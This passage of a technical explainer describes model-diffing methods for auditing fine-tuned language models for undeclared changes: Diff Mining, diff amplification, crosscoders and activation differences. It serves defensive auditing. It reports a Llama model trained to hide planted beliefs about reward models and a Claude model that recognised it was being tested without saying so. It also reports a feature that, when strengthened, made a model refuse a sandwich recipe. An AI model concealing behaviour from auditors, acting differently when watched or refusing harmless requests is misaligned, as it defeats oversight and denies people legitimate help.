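The method uses only a model's answers, so it works on models whose weights are private. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found several undocumented changes. The newer preview was less conversational than the stable version and used more headings, tables and mathematical notation. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing formatted equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge had estimated the frequency of the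 table hypothesis at 11.4%, close to the actual increase of 13.2 points.

In another test, the method missed the intended change in a copy of Gemma 2 9B that had been fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. It reported shorter answers and more factual errors, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption about gender, and the model rarely showed it even on those. Accuracy and frequency don't show when a change has been missed, because they measure only the hypotheses that the method proposed.

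A checker can estimate the rate of false alarms by running the same steps on two sets of answers from f, because any hypothesis that passes must then be a false alarm.

### Small changes in probability

Fine-tuning can raise a word's probability without making it common enough to appear in a sample of answers. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, therefore compare the two models' logits. For a token v that might follow a text x, they calculate

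Δ(v, x) = (g's logit for v after x) − (f's logit for v after x)

The texts come from ordinary web pages because the checker doesn't know what the fine-tuning was about. The method still works because a model fine-tuned on cake recipes often gives "cake" a slightly higher score even in unrelated text.

The next step, aggregation, combines these differences into one list of tokens. At each position in the texts, the software picks the K tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how often it picked each token and reports the K most frequent. The table shows invented values of Δ for three positions.

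| Text so far | "cake" | "oven" | "river" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train to Leeds leaves at | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Our new office has | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| She walked along the | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

With K = 2, the software picks "cake" three times and each of the other words once. "River" has the largest single increase, but "cake" comes first because its logit rises consistently. In practice, Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, with K = 100.

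If the fine-tuning covered several subjects, another form of aggregation can separate them by grouping tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about baking and about Python code, this produced one group of baking words and one of programming words. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

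Kocher and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about *reward models*, which score answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. In an earlier contest with the same 52 beliefs, some teams of auditors failed to uncover them after tens of hours of work. A single run of Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements.

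However, the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they looked for matches. With 52 beliefs on many subjects, a general word such as "math" or "Tech" could match one by luck. Even "chocolate" only suggests that an auditor should ask about recipes. The choice of text also matters. Words for colours appeared with Spanish or multilingual text, and one of the beliefs was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour.

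Diff Mining needs the logits for every token, so it doesn't work through a service that returns only answers or only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Both models must also divide text into the same tokens.

### Amplifying a rare behaviour

The difference in logits can also make a rare behaviour easier to trigger. Aranguri and McGrath proposed this in 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.) At each step of an answer, the software exaggerates the difference between the two models before choosing a token. One way to write this is

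amplified logit = g's logit + α × (g's logit − f's logit)

where α controls the strength. Suppose the first word of a dangerous answer has a probability of one in a million under f and one in 10,000 under g, and no other logit has changed. Fine-tuning has multiplied the odds of that word by about 100. With α = 1, amplification multiplies them by 100 again, so the checker sees the word about once in 100 attempts instead of once in 10,000.

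If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent. Kocher and colleagues note that some tokens may be so unlikely that the text breaks down before they appear. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it doesn't generate any text.

An amplified answer comes from neither f nor g, so the checker must still find out how often g would give a similar answer without amplification. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so it is more useful to measure the probability of the few tokens where the answer becomes dangerous.

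*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a related form of amplification and a second method. Auditors who have the weights can use the second method, which keeps only the dominant direction of the difference between the two models' weights. Planted behaviours tend to be concentrated in that direction.

### Features inside the network

A language model's internal activations can contain information that its answers never reveal. But each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* makes the list easier to read by rewriting it as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

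activations ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any given token. Many of the patterns, known as *features* or latents, correspond to something recognisable, such as a subject, a language or a type of request.

A *crosscoder* applies this idea to two models at once. It uses one set of strengths for both, but each feature has one pattern in f and another in g:

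f's activations ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ in f + strength₂ × pattern₂ in f + …

g's activations ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ in g + strength₂ × pattern₂ in g + …

If a feature's pattern in f is all zeros, the feature contributes nothing to f's activations and appears to be new in g. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two patterns to find what fine-tuning added.

### Features that only look new

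Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this comparison can be badly misleading. A crosscoder trained on the original and chat versions of the small model Gemma 2 2B identified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most were also present in the original.

The fault lay in the *L1 penalty*, which the standard crosscoder uses to keep most strengths at zero. Each active feature adds a cost:

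cost = strength × (length of its pattern in f + length of its pattern in g)

This cost can produce false "new" features in two ways. The first is *shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and the concept it represents contributes 1 unit to g's activations and 0.3 to f's. If the penalty is 0.8 per unit of length, training looks for the length d that minimises

(contribution − d)² + 0.8d

The best length is the contribution minus 0.4, or zero if that is negative. The pattern's length is 0.6 in g and 0 in f, so the feature looks new, even though f has the concept at 30% of its strength in g.

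The second is *decoupling*. A shared feature with strength 1 and length 1 in both models adds 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 2 in total if they are always active together. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder can represent one unchanged concept as two features, as if one concept had disappeared and another had been added.

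Minder and colleagues detect both problems with *latent scaling*. They calculate which multiple of a feature's pattern in g best fits each model's activations, then divide the multiple for f by the multiple for g. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to g, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the multiples are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for f and 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 for g, which gives a ratio of 0.3.

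They also trained the crosscoder with *BatchTopK*, which replaces the penalty with a quota and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, about 100 per token on average. A useful pattern no longer has to shrink, and splitting a concept in two now takes up two places in the quota instead of one. Most of the features that this version identified as exclusive to the chat model were in fact exclusive to it.

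Many of the features were also easy to interpret. One was active when the user stated something false. Another responded to stereotypes. It was strongly active when a user wrote that they disliked French people, but inactive when a user asked how to build a bomb. A separate feature covered requests for harmful instructions.

To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers added them to the original model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how much closer this brought the next-token probabilities to the chat model's. Near the start of an answer, the half of the features ranked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%.

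Together, the crosscoder's features closed 59% of the gap over whole answers, but the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A list of features can therefore omit much of what makes g behave differently. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in different situations. The main experiments covered only the middle layer of a small model.

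### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Averaging the difference between the two models' activations takes much less compute. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and Nanda tried this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran f and g on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged g's activations minus f's at each of the first five tokens.

They interpreted the average difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a model's activations and looked at which words the model produced. Second, they used *steering*, which adds a multiple of the difference to g's activations while it writes, exaggerating the effect of the fine-tuning. One of their models had been trained on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. For this model, the first method produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model answered a request for a joke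 about a barista and a physicist with a line about cat coffee.

The researchers tested 33 models with planted changes, including false facts, harmful advice and a secret word. An AI agent had to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With the activation results and five prompts, it identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results did so for 39%.

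These scores partly reflect unrealistic training data. All the examples used to fine-tune such a model share a theme, so the model can predict them better by always favouring that theme. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the average difference from g's activations. Three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

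Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grades no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for recognising only the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how well the method works on broadly trained models, and someone could hide a narrow change by mixing in unrelated text. But some developers fine-tune on a single narrow subject, and the method could work well on their models.

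Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on mixed data, with up to two unrelated texts for each fine-tuning text. At every ratio, it found more relevant words than the activation method, and the agent made better guesses using its results. The researchers suggest that Diff Mining can detect small changes in unlikely tokens, while the activation method needs a strong signal.

### Models with different structures

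Subtracting activations makes sense only if the two models have matching layers and neurons. A crosscoder doesn't need matching layers or neurons, because each feature has a separate pattern in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken used one to compare models with different structures, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because they help reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken's *dedicated feature crosscoder* reserves some features for the first model and some for the second, and leaves the rest shared. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually also produced more false ones.

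On the real models, it found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening each feature pushed its model's answers in the expected direction. When comparing two other models, the researchers unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

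Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied with the random starting point. In three training runs of the crosscoder, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find possible differences, then verifying each one separately.

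It is less promising for an ordinary fine-tuned copy. In early experiments with such pairs, the researchers found "mirror features", which are similar features that appear on both sides. This problem was already known from earlier crosscoders.

### Why a match is not a proof

A crosscoder finds shared features much as SAT sweeping finds candidate pairs of gates, by looking for matches on sample inputs. SAT sweeping then merges two gates only if a solver proves them equal. A crosscoder has no proof step, so a shared feature remains a guess based on a sample of text.

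The match is also approximate. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders accounted for about 82% of the variation in the models' activations, and an undeclared difference could be in the rest. If a planted change responds only to a trigger that never occurs in the sample, the crosscoder cannot learn it.

Two models can match perfectly in one layer and still behave differently. Both might have the same feature for requests about weapons, but f's later layers could turn it into a refusal and g's into instructions. Llama may also have a concept whose feature was found only in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude only that Llama has no directly corresponding pattern.

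Changing a feature and observing the effect provides stronger evidence. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a pattern that made Llama flatter its users and used the shared features to translate it into Qwen's activations. The translated pattern had a very similar effect on Qwen. This supports the claim that the features match for that behaviour on the prompts they tried, but a solver's proof would cover every input.

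### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they require and in how they did on known changes.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Common false alarm | Results on known changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses from answers | Answers | Describing and judging 1,500 pairs of answers | A pattern that is only a coincidence | Found harmful financial advice, missed the assumption about gender |
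| Diff Mining | All logits | Running both models on 1,000 short texts | A word with no connection to the change | Found words related to at least a third of 52 beliefs |
| Average activation difference | Activations | Running both models on 10,000 short texts | A training theme that barely affects answers | Identified the purpose of 91% of 33 models, but did badly with mixed data |
| Dedicated feature crosscoder | Activations | Training on 100 million pairs of activations | A feature that is not really exclusive | Recovered more exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders in a simulation |

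The results aren't directly comparable, because the planted changes differed in difficulty. A developer with full access could start with hypotheses from answers and Diff Mining, which take little compute, and train a crosscoder only if questions remain. Kocher and colleagues likewise recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps in an audit.

A newer approach, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true.

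*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team already uses, for monitoring, tools that translate activations into text, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

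### Sorting the findings

Once a method has described a change, the checker has to decide whether the developer declared it. An average rate across prompts isn't enough, because the same change can be allowed on some prompts and forbidden on others.

Suppose a developer declares that g should use a table whenever someone asks it to compare products. D contains those requests, and R requires a table. Of 1,000 test prompts, 100 are in D. f uses a table in 7 answers and g in 139, the same overall rates as in the Gemini comparison. If 95 of g's tables are for prompts in D, the other 44 are for the 900 prompts outside it. If all 7 of f's tables are also for prompts outside D, the rate there has risen from 0.8% to 4.9%, which the developer did not declare.

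The checker can sort other findings from the same copy in the same way.

| Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|
| g uses tables when comparing products | Declared |
| g uses tables in answers to unrelated questions | Undeclared |
| g gives no table when someone asks for a comparison in Spanish | A required change is missing |
| g gives shorter answers when comparing products | Allowed, because R says nothing about length |
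| g gives shorter answers everywhere else | Undeclared if the difference exceeds the tolerance |
| g has a new internal feature related to medicine | Unresolved until a prompt shows its effect |

A new feature isn't by itself an undeclared difference, because the specification covers only outputs. The checker can strengthen the feature to see what it does, then write prompts outside D that might activate it naturally. If g, without the strengthening, differs from f by more than the tolerance on one of these prompts, that prompt is a counterexample. Otherwise, the checker should record the feature as unresolved, since it may not have found the right prompt.

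When the checker confirms an undeclared change, the developer can repair g or ask the people who rely on it to accept a revised declaration D. Either way, the checker has to repeat the comparison on fresh prompts, because a repair can cause new side effects and a revised D was written to fit the old prompts.
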